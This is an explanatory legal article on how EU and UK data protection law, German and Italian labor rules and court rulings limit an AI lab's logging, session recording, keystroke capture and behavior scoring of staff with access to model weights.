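# Privacy and labor law limits on logging the activity of AI lab staff with access to model weights

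## What logs of weight access record about staff, and which law applies

Companies that develop large AI models record what their staff do with and around the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The records help a lab detect theft and help outside reviewers (auditors, evaluators and public authorities) check its security claims. Because the records are also about people at work, data protection law (the rules on using information about people) and labor law limit what an employer may record, how long it may keep the records and who may see them. In some countries, staff representatives must agree before the recording starts.

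No court or regulator appears to have ruled on logs of weight access, so lawyers have to reason from decisions about other workplaces. Their conclusions depend largely on how much a log records and where the staff member works.

### Why labs log staff and reviewers want the logs

An employee with weight access, meaning the technical ability to read, copy or change a model's weights, can steal them without having to break in like an outsider. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organization RAND (2024), draws on interviews with 32 experts, many of them from AI companies, government and the security industry. It describes ways to obtain weights through employees, including bribery, extortion and placing trained candidates in sensitive jobs. A recruiter can hide whom he works for and tell an employee who finds the company too secretive that the files will serve transparency,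 so the employee may never think of it as theft.

RAND sorted defenses into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker that each should stop. Logging grows with the level, as the first four show:

| Level | Attacker | Logging and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Which account reached the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | All sensitive interactions, in a store that accepts new entries but no edits |
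| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Manual review of samples, automated detection of anomalies |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Logs that hardware protects from editing, alerts on any interaction outside known patterns, "some level of employee monitoring" for people with direct access |

Measures against insiders begin only at SL3, where the lab runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, screens people with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also tells staff that it monitors their interactions with the weights, because monitoring deters only those who know about it. This advice is consistent with data protection law, which generally requires openness with staff.

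To guard against insiders, RAND put more stress on reducing the number of people with access and narrowing what each of them can do than on logging. At SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. A researcher with an output quota of one gigabyte a month would need about 83 years to steal a one-terabyte model, and more than eight years even if a tenth of the data were enough to be useful. A lab with such a limit will find it harder to argue that it must also record everyone's screen.

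RAND offered the levels as guidance for security teams and said it did not intend to set a standard. Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) dealt with research know-how, which is held in documents, conversations and people's heads, and its measures reach much further into working life. The third level includes software that learns each user's normal behavior and reports deviations, as well as spot checks on employees. The fourth adds a program of "insider-risk surveillance" that combines building-entry logs, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of messages. The report explains that these measures do not transfer easily to weights, because a secret that can leak in a conversation calls for broader restrictions on daily work than a file on a guarded server. A lab that cites the 2026 measures to justify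 reading the messages of staff with weight access is therefore relying on an argument made about research know-how.

Lab security is also a legal requirement in the European Union, where the AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to protect them adequately. A code of practice describes one way to comply. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can show compliance by following it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying legal duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

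The code's security appendix requires signatories to plan for insider threats, which include accidental leaks and hostile acts by people or AI models. The measures aimed at people are background checks on anyone who has or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights, training in recognizing insider threats, and "periodic personnel integrity testing." The lab also keeps a register of every device that stores weights, sets alerts for copying to devices it does not manage, and rechecks each person's authorization at least every six months. It installs intrusion detection tools on all networks and devices, and a security team monitors the alerts.

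Session recording and keystroke logging are not on that list, and signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. A lab would therefore struggle to claim that EU law on AI compels it to record screens, although it can fairly say that the law compels it to take insider theft seriously. Two of the code's requirements are also subject to data protection law. After a theft of weights, the lab must send the Commission's AI Office a first report within five days, redacted "to the extent necessary to comply with other Union law." It must also keep the incident documents for at least five years, again without prejudice to other EU law.

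Outside reviewers check whether a lab follows its security policy. If the policy allows 20 people to copy weights, a reviewer can compare the log with the list of approvals to see whether anyone else copied them. RAND included a mandatory review by an accredited third party from SL2 upward. Under the code, a lab that lacks sufficient expertise of its own commissions regular independent security reviews and includes the available reports in its model report to the AI Office. Neither document requires the lab to hand over raw logs with names in them. The pressure to do so comes from reviewers who want to check the evidence themselves.

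### Five levels of logging

The example here is a hypothetical lab where 24 people have weight access: 14 in San Francisco, 6 in London and 4 in Munich, where the office has 60 staff in all. The lab wants to record the sessions of all 24 and have an outside review every year. Suppose one of the 24 connects to a weight server late one evening and copies a model she has no reason to copy.

Level 1 is the access log. It records the account that reached each file or system, when, and from where. It would show that her account read the weight files at 11:40 p.m. from an unfamiliar address, but not where the files went afterward or whether she or someone else with her password was using the account. A year of entries would also reveal her hours, her holidays, the nights she worked away from home, a gap every second Tuesday that fits a course of medical treatment, and an absence on the day of a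 strike.

A command log, level 2, adds each instruction the employee gave the server. This lets an investigator tell a training run from a transfer and see the destination she typed. A manager can also see her commands per hour, failed attempts and repeated corrections, and only a rule stops anyone from using them in a performance review.

Level 3 is session recording, a full record of what a user typed and saw during one connection to a protected system. It is useful when a command looks innocent. If the command log holds only the name of a script, investigators can replay the recording to see what the script printed on the screen. How much the recording reveals about the user's private life depends on what it covers. A recording of only the window connected to the weight server contains mostly work. If the connection opens a whole remote desktop with mail and chat running, the recording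 also captures messages on the screen, such as one from a colleague about his illness or his plans to start a union group. That colleague may be one of the 56 people in Munich who have no weight access and whom nobody warned about the recording.

Keystroke logging with screenshots, level 4, records every key pressed on a device, in any program, along with images of the screen. Meta brought the practice into an AI company with its 2026 keystroke capture program. Such logging could catch preparations that never involve the server, such as a message to a buyer. It also records an employee's bank password, a search about symptoms, a chat with a union representative and sentences deleted before sending. *Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024) documented that the security software vendor Forcepoint promised employers an "over-the-shoulder view" of the employee's computer.

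Level 4 seems to add little protection for weights. From SL2 upward, RAND called for keeping weights exclusively on servers, so a bulk copy has to pass through systems that levels 1 to 3 already cover. RAND does not mention keystroke logging in any of its measures up to SL4. The screenshots are themselves worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues counted observable screens among the channels through which research secrets leak, and their third level restricts screen capture on the machines where researchers handle such secrets. Keeping an archive of researchers' screens is hard to reconcile with that advice.

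Behavior scoring, level 5, is software that combines many logs to rate how unusual or risky a person's activity is. It can detect a theft spread over hundreds of small transfers that would each go unnoticed, but most of its alerts will involve innocent people. If each of the 24 people works 250 days a year, the software rates 6,000 person-days. A false alarm rate of 1 percent, chosen only for illustration, yields 60 false alerts a year in a lab where the number of real thefts is probably zero. Someone then has to investigate each one, usually by opening the more detailed logs.

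Unlike the other levels, scoring produces information that nobody recorded. Christl reviewed documentation for Forcepoint and Microsoft products and found that the vendors offered to assess whether employees were in financial distress, had become less productive, planned to leave or expressed "negative sentiment." Microsoft singled out "disgruntled employees" with poor performance reviews, and Forcepoint suggested watching for "internal activists." Christl warned that employers could use such tools against organized labor. The evidence is limited to manuals and marketing, which show what vendors offered but not what employers did or how well the inferences worked. Another limitation is that a fund of the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, supported the research. Christl also noted that employers can limit monitoring with these products to the few people who have access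 to sensitive resources and can hide names from the analysts.

The numbering is only a rough guide to intrusiveness, because much depends on how the monitoring is configured. A score that uses only the volume and timing of traffic from the weight servers, which is close to what RAND had in mind at SL3, is less intrusive than a screenshot every minute. If the score draws on messages, badge data and personnel files, it is more intrusive than anything else on the scale.

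AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own after an engineer starts them, increasingly enter the commands that these logs record. Data protection law still applies if an agent runs under a named engineer's account, because the log shows what she asked for and when, and the lab will hold her responsible for the result. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a candidate's examination script, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. A log kept to establish which engineer was behind an agent's actions easily meets that test. A lab could run its agents under a shared account with no link to anyone, but it could then no longer use the logs to hold staff accountable, which is why it keeps them.

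### The basic legal concepts

Most of the vocabulary comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes an account name in an access log or a staff number that someone can trace to a name. Pseudonymization means replacing names with codes that can be reversed only with separately held information (the key). It reduces the harm from a leak or from a manager looking through the log out of curiosity, but the log remains personal data for a lab that holds the key.

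The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. In the example, the controller is the lab, possibly together with a local subsidiary that employs the staff. A processor handles data only on the controller's instructions, as a cloud company does when it merely stores the recordings.

A controller needs a legal basis for each use of data. For security logs, the natural candidate is legitimate interests, which covers data use that an organization needs and that the person's own interests do not override. Consent is a poor substitute because an employee who fears for her job cannot freely refuse. A related requirement is proportionality, which means that monitoring must serve a legitimate aim, be suited to it, intrude no more than necessary and not outweigh the person's rights. The five levels matter most for the third condition, because at each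 level one can ask whether the level below would have been enough. The controller must also write an impact assessment, which analyzes the risks and safeguards, before any data use that is likely to carry a high risk for people.

Labor law gives employees a collective say. Employees at a workplace can elect a works council, a body with statutory rights against the employer. These rights may include co-determination, the power to block a measure until the council agrees or a conciliation board decides. German works councils have this power over monitoring technology. If the council and the employer agree, they can sign a works agreement, a contract that binds the employer and applies to all the staff it covers, including those who object to it.

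### Which country's law applies

Labs often run one logging system for the whole company, but different laws can apply to its logs. Under Article 3, the GDPR covers the use of personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the computers are. Any stable arrangement through which real activity takes place is an establishment, so a branch office counts as much as a subsidiary. The recordings of the four Munich engineers therefore fall under the GDPR even if they go straight to a data center in Oregon. The recordings of the six in London fall under the UK GDPR for the same reason.

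The GDPR also applies to companies with no office in the EU if they monitor the behavior of people there. A lab with a single remote engineer in Lisbon can therefore fall under it by recording her sessions.

For the 14 people in San Francisco, the starting point is US federal law and California law, and the Munich office does not by itself change that. But if the lab had its Munich staff review everyone's recordings, the GDPR would probably cover the San Francisco staff's recordings too. The review would take place in the context of an EU establishment, and the GDPR protects people regardless of nationality or residence.

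Which labor law applies depends mainly on where the employee works. Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, a version of which the UK has retained, a contract clause choosing California law cannot deprive an employee of the mandatory protections of the country where she habitually works. German works council rules apply to workplaces in Germany, whoever owns them. The rules cover the whole workplace, so a works council in Munich would represent all 60 people in the office, not just the four with weight access.

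The example lab's single plan therefore falls under three sets of rules, and the rules for its smallest group of staff may shape the design for everyone. The lab could build a separate, lighter system for Munich, but that becomes awkward when an engineer there shares a session with a colleague in San Francisco, because one recording then captures both, and the GDPR applies at least to the Munich engineer's part.

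## How the GDPR decides whether a log is justified

A lab needs a separate justification for each kind of log, because a good reason to record which account opened a weight file does not by itself justify recording the engineer's screen. The lab must first have a legal basis for the recording. Without one, the recording is unlawful however well the lab protects the data. Next, the recording must be necessary and fair to the people recorded, and the lab must then meet a series of practical duties. Breaching the GDPR's basic principles can cost a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

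### Choosing a legal basis

Article 6 lists six legal bases. Consent is a weak one for this log, even though the example lab could easily ask each of the 24 people with weight access to sign a form. Recital 43 (recitals are the explanatory notes in front of an EU law's binding articles) warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, and regulators have long seen such an imbalance between employers and employees. People can also withdraw consent at any time, so an engineer who planned to copy the weights could stop the lab from logging her activity by sending an email. If the lab then cut off her access, that would show she had never been free to refuse.

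A lab would be much better off relying on a legal obligation, because it would not have to weigh its interests against those of its staff, and staff would have no right to object. The obvious candidate is the security duty in Article 55 of the AI Act, which calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not mention logs, recordings or employees, but a lab could argue that it implies a duty to keep logs, because no competent security team would call protection adequate without them.

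France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has rejected a very similar argument. Its *Recommandation sur le déploiement d’un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026) covers web filters that inspect and log employees' browsing, and accepts legal obligation as a basis only where a legal text imposes the obligation explicitly. The GDPR's own security duty, in Article 32, is worded about as generally as Article 55, and the CNIL considers that it does not by itself oblige an employer to install such a filter. The recommendation is not binding and does not discuss the AI Act, but its reasoning is easy to apply to Article 55. Article 55 also requires providers to document and report serious incidents. This more explicit duty could support keeping records of an actual theft, but it does not cover routine logging of all staff.

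That leaves legitimate interests, which the CNIL accepts for security logging. The test has three steps: identifying a legitimate interest, establishing that the data is needed for it, and weighing that interest against those of staff. Recital 49 helps with the first step by recognizing data use that is "strictly necessary and proportionate" for network and information security as a legitimate interest. It mentions preventing unauthorized access to networks as an example. But it defines security in terms of protecting personal data, and labs guard weights for other reasons.

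The gap probably matters little, because protecting valuable property is a legitimate interest in its own right. In *TK* (2019), a case about security cameras in a Romanian apartment building, the EU's Court of Justice required the interest to be real and not hypothetical at the time of recording, but it did not require that a crime had already happened. A lab that has never lost its weights can therefore point to the general threat, which RAND's interviews help document.

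If the lab relies on legitimate interests, each employee can object under Article 21 on grounds relating to her own situation. The lab must then stop processing her data unless it shows compelling grounds that override hers. The risk of theft will usually be compelling, but an engineer whose medical treatment is visible in the logs may still be able to insist on an adjustment, such as hiding her absences from the analysts.

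### Necessity and balancing

To show that a log is necessary and not just useful, the lab must consider whether a less intrusive measure would protect the weights about as well. In *TK*, an owners' association installed cameras after an intercom and magnetic cards had failed to keep thieves out, and the Court counted this in the association's favor. The Court also wanted the national judges to consider whether the cameras could run only at night, or blur areas that did not need surveillance.

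For a lab, the equivalent of the intercom is RAND's limits on access and output. A lab that has not tried these limits will have difficulty arguing that session recording is necessary. The equivalent of blurring is recording only the window connected to the weight server.

The balancing test then weighs the remaining intrusion against the lab's interest. Recital 47 makes people's reasonable expectations a factor. Someone who works on a guarded server expects it to log her commands, but would hardly expect the lab to store a message to her doctor because it was open in another window. The consequences for the employee also count, and an employer lost badly on this factor in a 2024 French case.

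On December 19, 2024, the CNIL fined a real estate company €40,000 for excessive surveillance. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), software on employees' computers registered each time they didn't touch the keyboard or mouse for longer than a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. The company could deduct these periods from their pay unless they justified them or made up the time, according to another firm, Arthur Cox (2025). The software also measured how long employees spent on particular websites and programs and took regular screenshots, at intervals management chose case by case. Cameras on the premises continuously recorded images and sound, even during breaks, and supervisors could watch live on a mobile app.

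The CNIL concluded that the software intruded disproportionately on employees' rights, so the company could not rely on legitimate interests and had no legal basis for the monitoring. The company had also written no impact assessment and told its staff too little. The CNIL kept the fine low because of the company's small size and finances.

A lab can fairly say that measuring productivity and docking pay has little to do with guarding weights. The cameras are harder to distinguish, because the company had installed them to prevent theft and the CNIL still found the continuous filming with sound excessive. The CNIL also faulted the company for letting several people view the monitoring data through one shared administrator account, so nobody could trace who had looked at what. A lab that records sessions therefore also needs to log who views the recordings.

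### Minimization, retention, notice and the impact assessment

Data minimization means collecting only what the purpose requires. For web filters, the CNIL listed the user's identity, the computer's address, all or part of the web address visited, the time, the site's category, and whether the filter allowed the visit. This is close to a level 1 log. Filters often have to decrypt traffic to find malicious code, and the CNIL wants employers to exempt sites such as those of banks, health services and public authorities. It also advises against keeping the content of a request unless the filter detects something malicious.

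The recommendation explicitly excludes tools that inspect outgoing data for leaks, which matter most to a lab, so it offers only an analogy. The technique could still work for session recording. The recorder could overwrite footage after a week, for example, unless an alert or an investigator's documented request preserves a session.

Minimization applies alongside purpose limitation, the rule against reusing data for an incompatible purpose. If the lab collected command logs to detect theft, a manager cannot later use them to check how fast employees type. The lab should enforce this limit with access rights, because someone preparing a dismissal can easily forget a written policy.

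The CNIL (2021) recommended keeping logs for six months to a year, in storage that is separate from the main system and does not allow overwriting. Its 2026 recommendation repeats this range and adds that an employer must justify and document anything longer. By contrast, Christl found that Microsoft's Sentinel security software could draw on up to seven years of past data.

A lab's best argument for keeping logs for a long time is that theft can be slow. Under RAND's output limit, an insider would need years to take a useful part of a model, and a one-year log would show only a fraction of the theft. But the lab could detect slow theft by keeping a running count of the data each account has moved, and delete the underlying entries after a year. The AI Act's code of practice does not justify keeping everything for five years either, since that period applies to incident documents.

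When the lab collects the data, Article 13 requires it to tell staff what it records, why, on which legal basis, who receives the data and how long the lab keeps it. The notice should mention any outside reviewers who will see the logs. The CNIL also wants employers to inform each user individually, on arrival at the latest, and to explain how the system works in practice. The 56 people in Munich without weight access need a notice too if a colleague's session recording can capture their messages.

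Staff can also ask for a copy of their data under Article 15. In a decision of March 12, 2026, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, considered the case of a company that had handed over only the strictly personal messages from an email account, arguing that work messages were its property. The Garante objected to the refusal, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo. The company had also kept browsing logs for 12 months and email backups for five years after people left, without mentioning either in its privacy notice. An engineer could similarly demand the recordings of her own sessions. The lab could black out trade secrets and other people's data, but it could not withhold everything just because it owns the servers.

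The lab must finish any impact assessment before the logging starts. For web filters, the CNIL expects an assessment if the system meets at least two of four criteria: sensitive or highly personal data, large scale, vulnerable people and systematic monitoring. Employees can count as vulnerable because of their employer's power over them, so systematic monitoring of staff will usually meet two criteria. On that reading, even an access log needs an assessment once the lab uses it to watch for suspicious behavior. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the lab must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

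### Sensitive data and automated decisions

Article 9 prohibits the use of data revealing, among other things, someone's health, religion or trade union membership, unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court of Justice held that when a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate out the sensitive items, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one. A recording of an entire desktop will eventually contain such an item, such as a colleague's message about being ill.

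It is uncertain how far this prohibition extends. In *OT* (2022), the Court treated data as sensitive even if they reveal such a fact only indirectly. Taken literally, that could cover an access log with a gap every second Tuesday, and few logs would be lawful. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a more practical approach in its guidelines on security cameras, which apply the prohibition if someone uses the footage to deduce sensitive facts. The Court's later *Meta* ruling is hard to reconcile with this approach because it gave no weight to the company's intent. A lab does best to keep sensitive data out of its logs by recording fewer programs, and to forbid analysts to infer sensitive facts.

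Behavior scoring can also fall under Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. A lab therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends.

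*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which drivers challenged Uber's deactivation of their accounts, which its systems had flagged for suspected fraud. For three of the four drivers, the court found no proof of meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had the knowledge or authority to change the outcome. If a score blocks an engineer's connection for an hour until a colleague checks the alert, the effect on her is probably too small for Article 22 to apply. A suspension affects her much more, so in the lab with 60 false alerts a year, someone who understands the logs should hear her explanation before she is suspended.

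The purpose of the scoring also matters under the AI Act. As Arthur Cox noted, the act classes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior as high-risk. A lab could reasonably argue that software scoring only traffic from the weight servers falls outside that description, but not if the software also reports "decreased productivity".

### What national employment rules can change

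The test varies somewhat between EU countries because Article 88 allows member states to adopt "more specific rules" on employee data, by law or through collective agreements, including works agreements. These rules must contain suitable and specific measures to protect employees' dignity, legitimate interests and fundamental rights, particularly for transparency, data transfers within a group of companies and workplace monitoring.

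Germany used this power to pass section 26 of its Federal Data Protection Act, which allows employers to use data necessary for the employment relationship. Middel, in *Workplace surveillance in the light of employee data protection*, traced the section to a 2009 provision whose drafters said it merely summarized existing case law. Under that case law, an employer could intrude on an employee's private sphere only as far as was absolutely necessary.

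Section 26 adds little to the GDPR, and this later became a legal problem. In case C-34/21, teachers' representatives in the state of Hesse objected that the education ministry was livestreaming lessons during the pandemic without asking teachers for consent. The ministry relied on a state law with nearly the same wording as section 26. On March 30, 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a national rule counts as "more specific" only if its content is distinct from the GDPR's general rules and it includes the protective measures that Article 88 demands. A rule that only repeats the GDPR's requirement that data use be necessary does not meet this test. National courts must disregard a rule that fails the test, unless it qualifies as a legal basis on other grounds.

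The ruling concerned Hesse, but the central clause of section 26 has the same weakness. The example lab should therefore base its Munich recordings on the GDPR itself. A works agreement would not exempt the lab from the test. In *K GmbH* (2024), about a German company that moved staff data to a cloud system, the Court held that such agreements must also meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, and that judges can review them fully.

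Italian law generally requires an agreement with staff representatives before an employer uses systems that can monitor workers remotely, though it exempts the tools workers need to do their jobs. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025) describes how the regional government of Lombardy treated its logging as exempt. The region kept logs of employees' browsing, including failed attempts to open blocked sites, for 12 months, and email metadata, such as senders, recipients and subject lines, for 90 days.

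Lombardy had a better defense than most employers. One contractor held the browsing logs by computer address, a second could link the address to a machine, and a third could link the machine to an employee. No contractor could identify an employee on its own. The region said that no alert in the previous 12 months had been serious enough to justify combining their records, and that it had never used the logs to check on an employee. It also pointed out that Microsoft had set the 90-day period and that administrators could not shorten it. The region signed agreements with the unions only after the inspection.

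The Garante fined the region €50,000 for keeping the data without the necessary safeguards, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Metadata, the Italian Data Protection Authority intervenes on the Extension* (2025). The region had broken the rule on monitoring systems and had not done an impact assessment. The Garante also ordered it to limit the browsing logs to 90 days and anonymize them afterward, according to DLA Piper (2025), which thought a private company would have faced a considerably higher fine. Splitting up the identities is a sensible precaution, but it evidently does not replace the required steps. The 90-day limit is also much shorter than the CNIL's six months to a year, so a lab with one retention period for all of Europe should not assume that the French figure is safe everywhere.

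### The test at each of the five levels

No authority has worked through these steps for weight access, so the following results for the four engineers in Munich are inferences.

The level 1 access log should be easy to justify. It holds little data, staff expect it, and without it the lab could not tell whether anyone had accessed the weights. The lab should write a short impact assessment, delete entries within a year, and prevent line managers from seeing records of evening work and absences.

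A command log on the weight servers will probably pass too, since the access log alone cannot show where the files went. Logging every command on her laptop would be harder to justify. Commands sometimes contain passwords, which the system should mask before storing the commands.

The arguments are most evenly matched on session recording. A security chief could defend recording the whole desktop on the grounds that it affects very few people, who took jobs with unusual access and know about the recording. Nobody can recall a copied model, whereas a bank can sometimes reverse a transfer and a company can change stolen passwords. The thief can run the model for years, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The chief could argue that, with a possible loss of that size, the lab should not have to prove that lighter logs have failed, because it could only prove this after a theft.

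The engineers' representative could argue from the same facts that if a theft cannot be undone, the lab must prevent it, which recording alone does not do. At 10 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy, so the theft would probably be over before anyone looked at the recording. Output limits and a second person's approval for copying would stop the transfer without requiring a view of anyone's screen. Recording still has some value for deterrence and investigations, but the lab can get most of that value by recording at the gateway, the controlled entry point for every connection to the weights. A recording there captures commands and script output but not mail, chat or the browser.

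The reply seems stronger. A gateway recording would miss an engineer who photographs her screen or arranges a sale by chat, as the security chief could point out. But no one can copy a terabyte of weights by photographing a screen, and the seller would still have to move the files past the gateway. Recording at the gateway would therefore probably pass the test if the lab deleted the footage after a few weeks, keeping it longer only when there was an alert. Recording whole desktops would probably fail the necessity requirement. The result could change if engineers had to work with the weights on their own machines, but then a regulator might well ask why the lab had arranged things that way.

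Level 4, keystroke logging with screenshots on every device, fails more clearly. It adds little protection as long as the weights stay on servers, and it collects the private and sensitive material that the earlier steps are meant to keep out. German and European courts have ruled on keyloggers, and they leave some room for using them against a specific suspect.

Whether behavior scoring is justified depends on the data used. A score based on the volume and timing of traffic from the weight servers reuses data that the lab already holds lawfully, for the same purpose, and spares analysts from reading everyone's logs. It has a good chance of being justified if people check the alerts and analysts see codes instead of names until an alert warrants identifying someone. Adding messages, badge data and performance reviews would bring in sensitive data and a change of purpose, and the lab would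 have to show why the narrower score was inadequate. The lab seems unlikely to be able to show this for 24 people, since it already logs every connection they make to the weights.

### How the Digital Omnibus could change employees' rights

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. For staff with weight access, the most important change concerns the right to obtain a copy of their data. Today the reason for a request does not matter. In *FT* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a malpractice claim. Turki reports that under the proposal, an employer could resist a request by arguing that it served a purpose other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A lab could make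 this argument against an engineer it dismissed after a false alert, even if she were requesting logs that might clear her.

The Commission also wanted to relax the test for automated decisions. At present, an employer has trouble arguing that a contract requires an automated decision if a human could decide equally well. Under the proposal, the possibility of a human decision would no longer be enough by itself to defeat that argument. Another change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which would have affected coded logs.

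The Commission defends the package as simplification and, as Turki notes, expects it to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It also said that it did not intend to weaken protections, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). The case for simplification has some merit for access requests. Redacting a year of session recordings to answer one request could take weeks, and a lawyer might make the request mainly to push an employer into a settlement.

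Trade unions and their allies answer that employees often have no other way to find out what their employer recorded. AK Europa (2026), which speaks for Austria's chambers of labor in Brussels, called access the central right of the people whose data are at stake. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four earlier cases of workplace data abuse that had led to enforcement or successful claims. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to learn how the company's systems affected their work, and in 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to disclose specified data. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec concluded that similar outcomes would become more difficult, because workers might have to write narrower requests and fight refusals first. Four cases that workers mostly won cannot show how often this would happen,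 and the two could only predict how judges would read the new text. But the Commission carried out no impact assessment of its own, so it has little evidence to counter their analysis.

Negotiations among the member states have already weakened the proposal. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, noted in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise text dropped the changes to the rules on automated decisions. A later text clarified that a new exemption from the duty to inform people would not apply to employment, according to Agence Europe. In June 2026, Germany and seven other states asked for more time, as the Czech industry association AAVIT reported in *Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, and it keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

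Parliament has to settle its position before final negotiations can begin, and it was still debating the package in mid-November. Its committees' draft report largely preserves the existing safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to the news service MLex in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. For now, a lab should expect to answer an engineer's request for her logs even if she plans to use them against it in court.

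## What courts have ruled on keystroke and screen capture

The GDPR's balancing test leaves employers and staff a lot of room to disagree, but a few court rulings narrow that room. The ruling that matters most for the four engineers in Munich came from Germany's Federal Labor Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) on July 27, 2017 (case 2 AZR 681/16). The employer had used software that recorded every keystroke and took screenshots, which amounts to level 4 logging.

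### The German keylogger case

An IT company had employed a web developer since 2011 and banned private use of its computers. In April 2015, when it made a network available, it told staff that it would log all internet traffic and the use of its systems, according to *Überwachung mittels Keylogger* (2017), a summary of the court's press release. Staff had a week to object, as the lawyer Neumann reported in *The Federal Labour Court on data collected by keyloggers*, but nobody did.

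The company then installed a keylogger on the developer's work computer. When managers confronted him with what they had found, he admitted to at most three hours on a science fiction computer game over several months and ten minutes a day on email for his father's firm, and said it was all during breaks or idle time (Schreiner, 2018, *Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit*). The keylogger files suggested far more private use. The company dismissed him without notice and, in case that failed, with notice as well, but he won at every level in court.

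The judges first ruled that staff had not consented, because failing to object is not consent. According to Schreiner, they also hinted that the monitoring would have been unlawful even if the developer had agreed to it. The only remaining legal basis was the 2009 forerunner of section 26, which set a test of necessity. The court held that a keylogger met this test only if concrete facts supported a suspicion that the employee had committed a crime or another serious breach of duty. The company had no such facts, although it already suspected the developer of pursuing other activities at work when it installed the software, according to the law firm Orrick's *Germany*. Suspicion without concrete facts is therefore evidently not enough.

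The court set such a strict standard because a keylogger reveals so much. Neumann described an almost complete profile of someone's private and professional computer use, including passwords, credit card data and PINs. The employee cannot mark anything as private, and regular screenshots make the intrusion worse. The judges compared this monitoring to constant video surveillance. By contrast, they accepted that an employer may store browser history temporarily and spot-check it to enforce a ban on private use, even without suspicion. Such a check shows the address, title and time of a visit, but not what the employee typed.

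Without the keylogger files, the company had only the developer's admissions. The court agreed with the lower-court judges that these did not justify dismissing someone who had never received a warning.

Accounts of the case differ on whether the monitoring was covert. Thuringia's data protection authority (TLfDI) wrote in *Keine Kündigung infolge illegaler Überwachung des PC!* (2017) that the employer had told staff about the keylogger, while the legal research institute ITM treated the case as one of secret use. The court itself, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, called the monitoring covert in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2017* (2017). According to Schreiner's report of the court's reasoning, the company's email played down the extent of the monitoring and did not mention keystrokes, so staff knew about some logging but not that it covered every key.

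The monitoring was therefore covert despite the notice. If a lab announced only that it "logs activity on company systems" and then recorded screens, that recording would also be covert. The lab has to name the technique, the systems and the recording times.

### Notice and suspicion in European human rights law

The European Court of Human Rights decided a similar case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), six weeks later. Its judgments apply in every country that has joined the European Convention on Human Rights, including Germany, Switzerland and the UK. A company had asked an employee to set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' enquiries. Company rules prohibited personal use. The company monitored the account for several days, printed out the employee's conversations with his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate, and dismissed him.

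By eleven votes to six, as SCL's *Employee Monitoring* (2017) recorded, the judges found that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. They did not rule that employers may never read messages. The fault lay with the Romanian courts, which had not properly examined whether the company had warned him in advance or why it needed to read the content. The judgment sets out what national courts must ask:

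- Did the employer tell the employee, clearly and beforehand, that it might monitor communications, and how?
- How far did the monitoring go? Courts should distinguish the flow of messages from their content, and consider how much the employer monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results.
- Did the employer have legitimate reasons? Reading content requires weightier ones.
- Could a less intrusive method have achieved the same aim?
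- What happened to the employee as a result, and did the employer use the results for the aim it had stated?
- Did the employee have adequate safeguards, above all against an employer reading content without having said that it might?

A lab that tells staff about its recordings has a good answer to the first question, but the second and third are harder. A session recording consists entirely of content, while an access log is more like a record of message flow.

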